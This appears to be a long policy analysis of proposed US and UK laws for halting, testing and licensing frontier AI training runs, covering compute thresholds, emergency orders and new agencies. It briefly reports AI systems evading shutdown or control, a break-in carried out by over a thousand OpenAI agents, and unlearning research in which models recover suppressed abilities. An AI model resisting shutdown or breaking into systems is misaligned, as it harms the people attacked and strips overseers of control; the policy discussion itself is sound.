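MPs didn't add Sobel's clause to the bill before it went to the Lords. In October the government tabled its own amendment, which would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes an October clause that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill was back in the Commons on 24 November, when MPs voted on a change to one of the Lords' amendments,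 according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

Sanders's moratorium bill (S. 4214) would act earlier than any shutdown order, by stopping companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It quotes a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training in an existing data centre.

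The freeze would still affect the size of future runs. The bill treats server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. On the same chips, a run that uses ten times the compute takes ten times as long, so a three-month run would become a 30-month run unless engineers found a more efficient way to train. The freeze would favour companies that already own the most chips.

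The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. One condition is government approval of AI products before release, but others concern jobs, electricity bills and the climate, so proof that frontier training was safe would not be enough to end the moratorium. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. The Energy Department could use subpoenas and inspections to check compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building despite the moratorium.

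### Testing a model before its release

Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days and require developers to take part before deploying an advanced system. Unlike a licensing law, it wouldn't require them to pass, according to the text that Legisletter reproduces. Developers would have to cooperate and hand over whatever the department requests, which may include the code, training data and weights. The department would then write a report on the risks, but the developer could release the model even if the report was alarming.

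The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment doesn't cover internal use or training. But the duty to cooperate starts earlier, because a company counts as a developer once it has taken steps to begin a training run. The department could apparently demand a half-trained model's weights and fine the company at least $1 million a day for refusing. It could then report its findings to Congress, but it couldn't order the company to stop training.

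Hawley's bill presents the programme as a way to collect evidence for later rules, and requires the department to recommend a permanent system within 360 days. The recommendations could include licensing, automatic monitoring of AI hardware and nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting evidence first makes sense if Congress has time to study the results before it needs to act.

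Kidron's separate "red lines" amendment in Britain would create something closer to a real licence. The government's AI Security Institute would have to approve certain AI services before anyone could offer them in the country. Each developer would have to show that its product couldn't evade shutdown, help build weapons or do several other dangerous things. Proving that a model can't do something is very difficult, so the institute might have to refuse almost every advanced model or accept much weaker proof than the amendment demands. Either way, it would decide after the main training was over.

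The Great American AI Act draft relies on disclosure and outside auditors. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire government-licensed organisations to check them. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for every day it continued. An auditor who discovered that a model had become more dangerous would have seven days to report it and would have to say whether a catastrophe was imminent. The draft's disclosure and auditing rules do not authorise the official who receives that report to issue an emergency order.

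### The power to suspend development

The FRONTIER Act came seven weeks after that draft and includes the order the draft lacked. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, crimes committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

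This definition requires a present risk but, unlike the mine inspectors' test, allows the disaster to be months away. The commerce secretary could argue that a half-trained model already presents a risk because of what it will probably be able to do in July. A court might insist on something more urgent, since "imminent" would otherwise add very little. But this wording fits training much better than a requirement that somebody has already suffered harm.

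#### When does a model in training become a frontier model?

The bill's definitions may not cover a model that is still being trained, though the sponsors may not have intended this. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than a set amount of compute. A model in its third week of pretraining may not have reached that amount, so its developer could argue that the order power doesn't apply yet. The bill also requires that somebody make the model available or use it "in interstate or foreign commerce", and the developer could argue that nobody has used a half-trained model for anything.

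The government could make a good case that the bill covers a model still in training. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer if it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can qualify before its training ends. It also lists development separately from internal use and deployment, and judges try to give every word in a statute some effect. American courts also interpret interstate commerce broadly. Still, a company could spend weeks of an emergency disputing the bill's coverage. Congress could prevent this by defining a frontier model to include one still in training that the developer expects to exceed the threshold.

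Once the model has crossed the threshold, the power covers all of its later training, because the bill counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. An order would also normally cover any model made by changing the weights, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company couldn't stop the run, copy the last checkpoint and continue under another name.

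#### How long before a judge could intervene?

The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

If the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June, the developer has until 11 June to request a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the secretary has until 11 July to decide. At the hearing, the government must show "adequate evidence", the standard the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. The provisional order expires by 16 July unless the secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

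No court can review the provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. In this example the developer could wait more than five weeks to see a judge, and that wait would take up most of the reinforcement-learning stage in the earlier imagined timeline. If the secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer might never get an ordinary court review. The secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, so an unjustified halt would last 45 days at most. Even so, letting a judge hear an urgent challenge while the order stayed in force would put little burden on the government and make the power easier to defend.

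#### Enforcement and older powers

The fine for defying an order could be $10 million a day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act, so the fine alone wouldn't deter the company in the earlier example. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also get up to 10 years in prison, which is a more serious threat. A court would also have to issue an injunction once the attorney general showed that a violation had happened or was about to.

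The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground. The bill would have blocked the June order if officials had justified the order by that risk. But an administration could still use export law and cite concern about foreign competitors, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

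The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California and New York laws. States couldn't require approval before training as part of an audit or certification scheme either. A state law that only let officials halt a dangerous run would not clearly fall into any of these categories, so California might still be able to pass one.

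#### What would the commerce secretary know?

The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations with access to their staff, systems and records. If one of these organisations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. Developers would also have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and large developers would normally send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

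Most of this would not take effect right away. The emergency power has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for the verifiers, and developers wouldn't need to hire one until a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take clients. For perhaps 18 months, the secretary could stop a run but would have no verifier inside the company to identify which run to stop.

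The bill also doesn't require developers to announce each run. A large developer would have to register before developing a frontier model, but the registration form covers its owners, addresses and contacts, not what it plans to train. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, which is negligible for a company spending billions.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee the verifiers and advise on emergency orders. The commerce secretary, a politician whose department must also promote American business, would make the final decision. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

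## What would a new department of AI add?

The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to halt a run with a commerce secretary who also has to promote American business. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would give oversight to a cabinet secretary responsible only for AI. The secretary's new department could see almost everything a developer does, but the sponsors' summary describes no procedure for stopping a particular run in an emergency.

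### A pause until the department is ready

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. It would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The law would work like a simultaneous halt order to every company with a large run under way, without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

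"Fully staffed" is a poor test for ending a pause because every agency has vacancies. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by planning a tiny department, filling its posts and publishing a few pages of rules. One who liked it could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty, and the Senate could also prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary. Ending the pause on the day the final rules take effect would leave less to argue about.

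Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a vacancy at the head of the department could prolong the pause, so developers would want the department open quickly, though they would also want its rules to be weak. By contrast, when 44 Republican senators vowed in 2011 to block any director of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) unless Congress changed its structure, the vacancy kept the bureau from using some of its powers.

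Enforcement would be hardest at the beginning. Companies would have the most to gain from a secret training run while their competitors had halted theirs, and the department responsible for inspections would barely exist. Until the department was operating, the government would have to rely on the Justice Department, whistleblowers and whatever technical staff it could borrow.

### From charter to release

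After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. Like a bank charter, it would give the company permission to be in the business. The department's rules would also require companies to submit plans for individual projects before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

In the imagined timeline, those two approvals would come eight months apart. The department would see the plan in February and decide on release in October. By then, employees would have been using the model for two months without further approval, unless the rules or the charter also covered internal use.

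The bill would address this gap by giving the secretary complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, including its data centres, as Wilkins describes it. Sanders and Casar say the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary would depend heavily on private verifiers and on what developers report. An official who can enter the data centre and query a checkpoint is much better placed to know that something has gone wrong in June.

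Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the secretary could also decide what counts as "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as the technology changes, according to Wilkins. Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act also starts from a number of operations, but the energy secretary could replace that definition only by a rule that Congress approves, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Waiting for Congress could leave the definition out of date for years. But changing the definition under the Sanders–Casar bill could expose people to prison, which is a good reason to make the secretary publish each change in advance and explain it.

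A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, which might help it judge, for example, whether a test result is alarming. But the secretary could ignore the board, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Congress could require the secretary to publish the board's advice and respond in writing, which would at least make the advice embarrassing to ignore.

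### Could the secretary stop a chartered run?

Suppose the department has chartered a company and accepted its plan, and a checkpoint later proves able to break into well-defended networks. The secretary would have several arguments for stopping the run, but each has a weakness.

Wilkins says that developers would have to comply with the department's directives, and a directive could tell a company to stop a training run. A judge would want to know which section of the law authorised the directive and what the secretary had to find before issuing it. The secretary could also say that the model now has a prohibited capability, which makes further development illegal. That would lead to a dispute about the bill's definitions, and the department might need the Justice Department to ask a court for an injunction. Third, the department could try to halt the run through its power to supervise the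 removal of dangerous capabilities, since engineers can hardly remove a capability while the run continues to strengthen it.

Suspending the charter may be the most natural way to halt a training run. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, counts a charter as a licence. An agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before suspending the licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action, much like the nuclear commission's rule on immediate orders. Under those exceptions, the secretary could suspend the charter the same day.

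However, the 1946 law only regulates how an agency suspends a licence. The power to suspend one has to come from another statute, so the Sanders–Casar bill would need to grant it clearly. The developer could also ask a federal court to put the suspension on hold, and a judge could let the run restart within days unless Congress limited the court's power to do so.

Suspending a charter is also a crude way to stop one run, because it shuts down the whole company. The company might have other harmless projects and millions of customers, so a secretary would hesitate to do it, just as prosecutors hesitate to dissolve companies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order can apply to a single model and has a deadline for each step. Congress could add that order to the Sanders–Casar bill, with earlier access to a judge, which would give the department both the information and the power to act on it.

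### Removing an ability and destroying a model

The department would supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removal may be harder to verify than the end of a project, though it sounds like a milder measure, because a model trained to refuse requests or perform badly on a test can keep much of the underlying ability. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods meant to make language models forget facts. They retrained the models on some of the facts, then asked about others that the retraining had not covered. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Methods may have improved in the two years since, but inspectors would still have to try to restore an ability before certifying that it was gone.

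In the summary, the department would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. If the model has stayed inside one company, this means deleting all its weights, checkpoints and backups. An inspector can watch engineers erase a disk but can't easily show that nobody made another copy, so the department would need records of every copy from the start of the run. Destruction, unlike a halt, is irreversible. If the finding that the model was superintelligent was mistaken, the company would have lost billions of dollars' worth of work, and investigators would have lost the best evidence of what the model could do. It would make sense to lock the weights away and destroy them only after a court had reviewed the finding.

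### How long do new agencies take?

The length of the pause depends on how fast the government can build the department. Recent precedents vary a great deal.

| Body | Law signed | Opened | What it started with | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 11 October 1974 | 19 January 1975 | The regulatory staff and rules of the Atomic Energy Commission | Could license and inspect reactors from the first day |
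| Department of Homeland Security | 25 November 2002 | 24 January 2003; most agencies moved in on 1 March | 22 existing agencies with about 180,000 employees | First clean audit of all its financial statements, for 2013 |
| CFPB | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | Powers and some staff from older regulators; many new recruits | First public enforcement action in July 2012; first Senate-confirmed director in July 2013 |

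The Department of Homeland Security opened quickly because it was made up mostly of existing agencies. Making them work as one department took much longer. GAO put the reorganisation on its list of high-risk federal programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, and warned that such changes can take five to seven years. The department's information technology and financial management were still on the list in February 2025.

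The lesson of this case is that cabinet rank brings a lot of administrative work, which the managers of a department of AI would have to do while still learning to judge frontier models. Their department would be far smaller, though, and bad accounts don't prove that an agency can't do its main job. Customs inspectors went on inspecting cargo while headquarters sorted out its computer systems.

The CFPB is a closer comparison because it had to recruit specialists and write new rules. Its bookkeeping was good from the start, with GAO approving its first financial statements, but politics caused more trouble. In January 2011 the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve concluded that, without a confirmed director, the bureau could use powers it inherited from older regulators but not some of its new ones, including supervision of payday lenders. President Barack Obama appointed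 Richard Cordray as director on 4 January 2012, while the Senate was away, and the bureau began supervising non-bank lenders the next day.

The bureau issued its central mortgage rule in January 2013, 30 months after Congress created the bureau and 11 days before a legal deadline. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law in March 2027 and the department worked at the same speed, it would issue its first major rule around September 2029. Some supporters may want a pause of two and a half years, but that is long for a measure the sponsors call temporary.

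The nuclear commission needed only 100 days because it took over people who already knew how to inspect reactors. No group of that size exists for AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but it is small. The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and weapons scientists who work mostly on other things. Moving these people into a new department would help it start work sooner. Congress could also let an existing secretary use the emergency powers in the meantime, as it let the treasury secretary run the CFPB until a director arrived.

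### Does the supervisor need cabinet rank?

In June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, introduced another bill to create a cabinet department. The House sent it to its oversight committee, according to wtfvote.us' *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors. Congress has other options, including an office inside an existing department and an independent commission.

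In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office within the existing Commerce Department. Under a Senate-confirmed official, the office would have reviewed frontier models for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The main check came before release, so the office would have needed an additional power to stop training. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after its introduction, but the FRONTIER Act has a similar official, an under secretary, and adds the power to stop training.

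An office in an existing department can open sooner than a new department because the lawyers, buildings and payroll are already there. But Commerce is an odd choice for the risks that worried Romney. The findings in the text published by GovInfo cite warnings from the Defense, State and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and others, none of them part of Commerce. Officials there would have to borrow much of their expertise and would report to a secretary who wants American companies to sell more.

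The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict until 1975, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics said it usually put promotion first. Congress split the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate. The same reasoning favours moving frontier AI oversight out of the Commerce Department, but that doesn't require a new cabinet department.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model law in April 2024 that would have created an agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. Developers would have needed its permit to train the most powerful models. In an emergency, its administrator could have suspended permits and temporarily stopped work without waiting for the president. The agency would have had a clearer power to halt a run than Sanders and Casar describe for their department,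 although its head would have ranked lower.

#### Expertise and pay

Making the supervisor a department would do little to help it hire good engineers. Ordinary civil-service salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, and frontier companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress lets the CFPB and the bank regulators set their own pay scales, and it could do the same for a department, a commission or an office. Even then, the government couldn't match the companies' pay, so it would have to attract people who wanted the work for other reasons or would come for a few years.

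People who join a regulator from industry for a few years usually go back, which makes capture more likely, where the regulator starts to serve the industry it regulates. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an inspector might judge a training run at a company that could soon offer them a job. A department that dealt only with AI would be especially exposed, because its budget and importance would grow with the industry. Requiring staff to wait before joining a developer, and banning them from owning shares in one, would reduce the risk but also make recruitment harder.

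#### Political control

An AI secretary in the cabinet can speak directly to the president and resist a defence secretary who wants a model finished quickly. But the president can dismiss the AI secretary for halting a company friendly to the president, or for refusing to halt one of its competitors. Even a justified halt could therefore arouse the same suspicion as the June order against Anthropic.

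Independent commissions are meant to prevent this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. A group of five could be slow in an emergency, so the commission lets senior staff issue urgent orders.

That independence is weaker than it used to be. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director for any reason. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. That June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said he was given no cause. A commission would still have some advantages, since its members vote, can publish dissents and don't all leave when the president does. But a developer worried about political orders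 would get more protection from a published standard and a quick hearing before a judge.

A hostile president can also make an agency stop working. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all supervision and enforcement, which gave lenders more freedom. Under a charter system, the same instruction would instead prevent new companies from getting charters and models from getting approval for release. A president who wanted faster AI development would have to keep the department open and make it approve everything. For supporters of strict rules, this is an advantage of requiring permission first, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the applications properly.

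### The case for the bill and the replies to it

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements are good evidence that some insiders share the fear, but weaker evidence for a new department, because someone could want a ban on superintelligence and prefer that a commission enforce it.

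Casar's own argument is more relevant to the department. He said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". In the statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he also said that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The comparison leaves out the laws in California and the European Union, but unlike a food truck, an American training run doesn't need a permit before it starts.

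The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, has argued since 2023 that governments should regulate sectors instead of technologies and enforce the laws they already have. Medical regulators, for example, know more about a diagnostic tool than a department of AI would. The argument is persuasive for finished products with a particular use. But a general-purpose model still in training doesn't belong to any sector yet, so no medical or banking regulator has a reason to watch it.

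The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' worries but wouldn't endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for a verifiable deal between the United States and China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect even without one.

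Someone who finds the whole bill too drastic could keep the charter and the inspectors and drop the general pause. Existing runs could then continue under temporary supervision, and officials would stop only those that looked dangerous. But nobody would be fully ready to supervise the runs for the first year or two.

President Trump objects on competitive grounds. That week he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that the United States was well ahead of China, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The country could lose its lead during a pause of two and a half years if Chinese developers kept going. The objection is much weaker against the department itself, since inspections and occasional halts would take far less time. Judging by the June order, the administration also accepts that some risks justify interrupting an American company.

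### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, so the Sanders–Casar bill has a better chance than when it was introduced, though its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes the party's plans as a sharp change from a Republican Congress that mostly promoted AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda on the first day, according to Wilkins.

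Democrats don't agree on how far to go. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that some preferred compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping rules, and Wilkins says it is unclear whether moderates will support this bill. InternetUA's *Демократи планують внести безліч законопроєктів щодо ШІ, коли отримають контроль над Конгресом* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, describes more modest plans, including independent tests of frontier systems, clearer liability for AI companies and protection from rising electricity prices. The account expects any such law to face great difficulty while Trump is president.

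Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats can't create a cabinet department on their own. They can hold hearings, and Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.

A smaller law has better prospects. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicted that Congress would pass a bill on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). A bill that Trump would sign probably wouldn't stop all advanced AI development until a new department opened. But it could give an existing official the power to order a halt, particularly since Obernolte, a Republican, has already written such a provision.

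## How would a supervisor decide that a system is covered?

Whichever official gets the power to halt a training run, the law has to define which systems that power covers. The American bills of 2025 and 2026 define them by the amount of computation used to train a system, by what that computation would cost, or by what the system can do. A company can work out the size and cost of a run before starting it, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the run is under way and there is a model to test.

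### Counting operations

The number of operations in a training run is roughly

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The run passes 10^25 operations after a little under three days and 10^26 after about 29 days.

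Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar pause covers systems at or above 10^25 operations. In the European Union, officials presume that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can add smaller models. The FRONTIER Act and Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act both use 10^26. The House text of the FRONTIER Act prints "10✖26", which would mean 260 operations, but a court would presumably correct such an obvious slip.

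The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 50% the example run passes 10^26 operations after 23 days, and at 30% after 39 days, so a supervisor would need the run's logs as well as the chips' specifications. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe a second method, based on the model's design. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text). Two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the two methods gave very different results, the supervisor would have reason to suspect that the records omitted some of the computation.

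Counting operations lets the law apply before a run is dangerous. European developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. Including foreseeable cases is essential because, if the company in the example could wait until two weeks after it reached the threshold, it would already have used almost six times that many operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model might not cover the first 29 days of the same run.

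### Pricing the computation

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing American cloud price. The homeland security secretary would determine that price, though rental prices vary with the chip and the contract. Assuming the chips in the example rent for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 operations.

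| Rule | Threshold | Time on the example's 100,000 chips | Rental cost at $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk; Sanders–Casar pause | 10^25 operations | 2.9 days | $17 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million | 16.7 days | $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act; Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | 28.9 days | $174 million |

The assumed price doesn't affect the order of the rows much. The cost threshold falls between the other two at any price from $1.44 to $14.40 an hour.

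As chips improve, $100 million buys more operations, so a cost threshold eventually stops covering a run of a given size, even if no one amends the law. That makes sense if only the largest runs of each year are dangerous, but not if a particular ability is dangerous however much it costs to develop. A chip shortage can also raise prices, which would bring smaller runs under the law. The secretary would have to say whether to use prices from the day of training or current prices, or a company might not know whether the law covers it.

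In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill is broader than the others in that its $100 million threshold counts computing power used to develop a system, which could include failed experiments and the production of training data. Owning the chips wouldn't help a company avoid the threshold, because the bill values computing power at the market price.

$100 million is very little for the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $100 million a day. A university or a small start-up still couldn't afford $100 million, but many well-funded start-ups could afford the $17 million it costs to reach 10^25 operations.

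### How many models are above each threshold?

There is no exact count of models at or above 10^25 operations for 2026, because many developers don't publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level by about mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

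The first model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models above the $100 million threshold should fall between the counts for the two compute thresholds, but the AI Kill Switch Act also requires $500 million in annual revenue from the system, and only a few companies earn that much from one system.

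*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the EU's evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, that would be between three and eight models per person. The paper also considers a relative threshold, which would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast for that rule is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This is much more manageable, but a developer can't apply the rule without knowing the size of the largest run, which may be a competitor's secret, so the supervisor would have to publish a figure regularly.

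Raising a fixed threshold is the simpler way to limit the number of covered systems, and the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would consider doing so at least every two years. The under secretary would also have to consider advances in algorithms, but couldn't lower the threshold, which is the obvious response to them. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years.

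The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible, since the homeland security secretary would update its definitions every year in whichever direction seemed right. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure. Experts and national governments have urged it to, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so.

### What the number leaves out

More efficient algorithms are one reason training compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Another is that computation late in development can add much more ability than the same amount used for pretraining. The FRONTIER Act counts this later computation in its total, but once a developer has crossed 10^26 operations, a supervisor cannot tell from the total that a short period of reinforcement learning has made the model much better at hacking.

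A company near the threshold could also argue that only the computation that adjusts the weights counts, and not the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The Risk Evaluation Act, as Legisletter reproduces it, defines computing power to include running models, but its threshold is still the amount with which somebody "trained" the system. A supervisor should count the attempts too, because the model can't learn from the run without them.

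#### Changes by somebody else

A company that downloads a model and trains it further usually uses much less compute than the original developer. Under the EU's guidelines, the result counts as a new model, for which the company is responsible, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials will generally presume that it does if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog. For a model originally trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25.

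The company may have no way to know the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for that case. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, which the 100,000 chips in the example would perform in about 23 hours.

A third is a very high threshold. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use tools. Most of the techniques they measured improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The one-third rule is only a presumption, so officials can still find that a smaller modification was significant, but only if they notice it.

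#### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability without repeating the computation that produced it. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations on the first model and 5 × 10^24 on the second. The second is below every threshold in the table, unless the law also counts some of the compute used to train the first. Even the FRONTIER Act's rule on models trained from a halted model might not cover a competitor that distilled the model before any halt order.

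Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that models with downloadable weights were only six or seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous ability might therefore give the supervisor about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

#### Computation after training

None of these thresholds reflects how much computation a company uses to run the finished model. With the same weights, a model can do better if it works on a problem for longer, or if thousands of copies divide the work. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in. Together they were far better able to search for a way in than a single copy would have been, with the same training compute.

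Some dangerous models need little compute. Models that design proteins or genetic sequences are usually far smaller than general ones. Biden's 2023 order therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. The European Commission uses 10^23 for a different purpose, to help define which models are general-purpose. The FRONTIER Act has no lower threshold for biology and covers only models adaptable to many tasks, so it would exclude a specialised biological model on both grounds.

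### Testing a half-trained model

If compute is only a rough guide, the supervisor could instead test checkpoints saved during the run. Testing a model in the middle of pretraining is harder than testing a finished product, because a base model continues text and hasn't learned to follow instructions. If asked to find a flaw in a program, it may produce more questions of the same kind. To find out what it could do, engineers have to fine-tune a copy and give it suitable software tools, which can take days. The main run continues in the meantime, so the result describes an outdated version of the model.

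A supervisor can rely more on a test that reveals a dangerous ability than on one that doesn't. If a checkpoint breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, and further training probably won't reduce it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the testers may have used a poor method or stopped too early.

Developers can predict some results before a run begins. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's average error on text from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also used runs with up to a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But it found other abilities hard to predict. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

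A gradual improvement can look sudden on tasks with many steps. Suppose an attack on a network needs 50 steps in a row and a failure at any one ends it. A checkpoint that completes each step with probability q completes the attack with probability q^50.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

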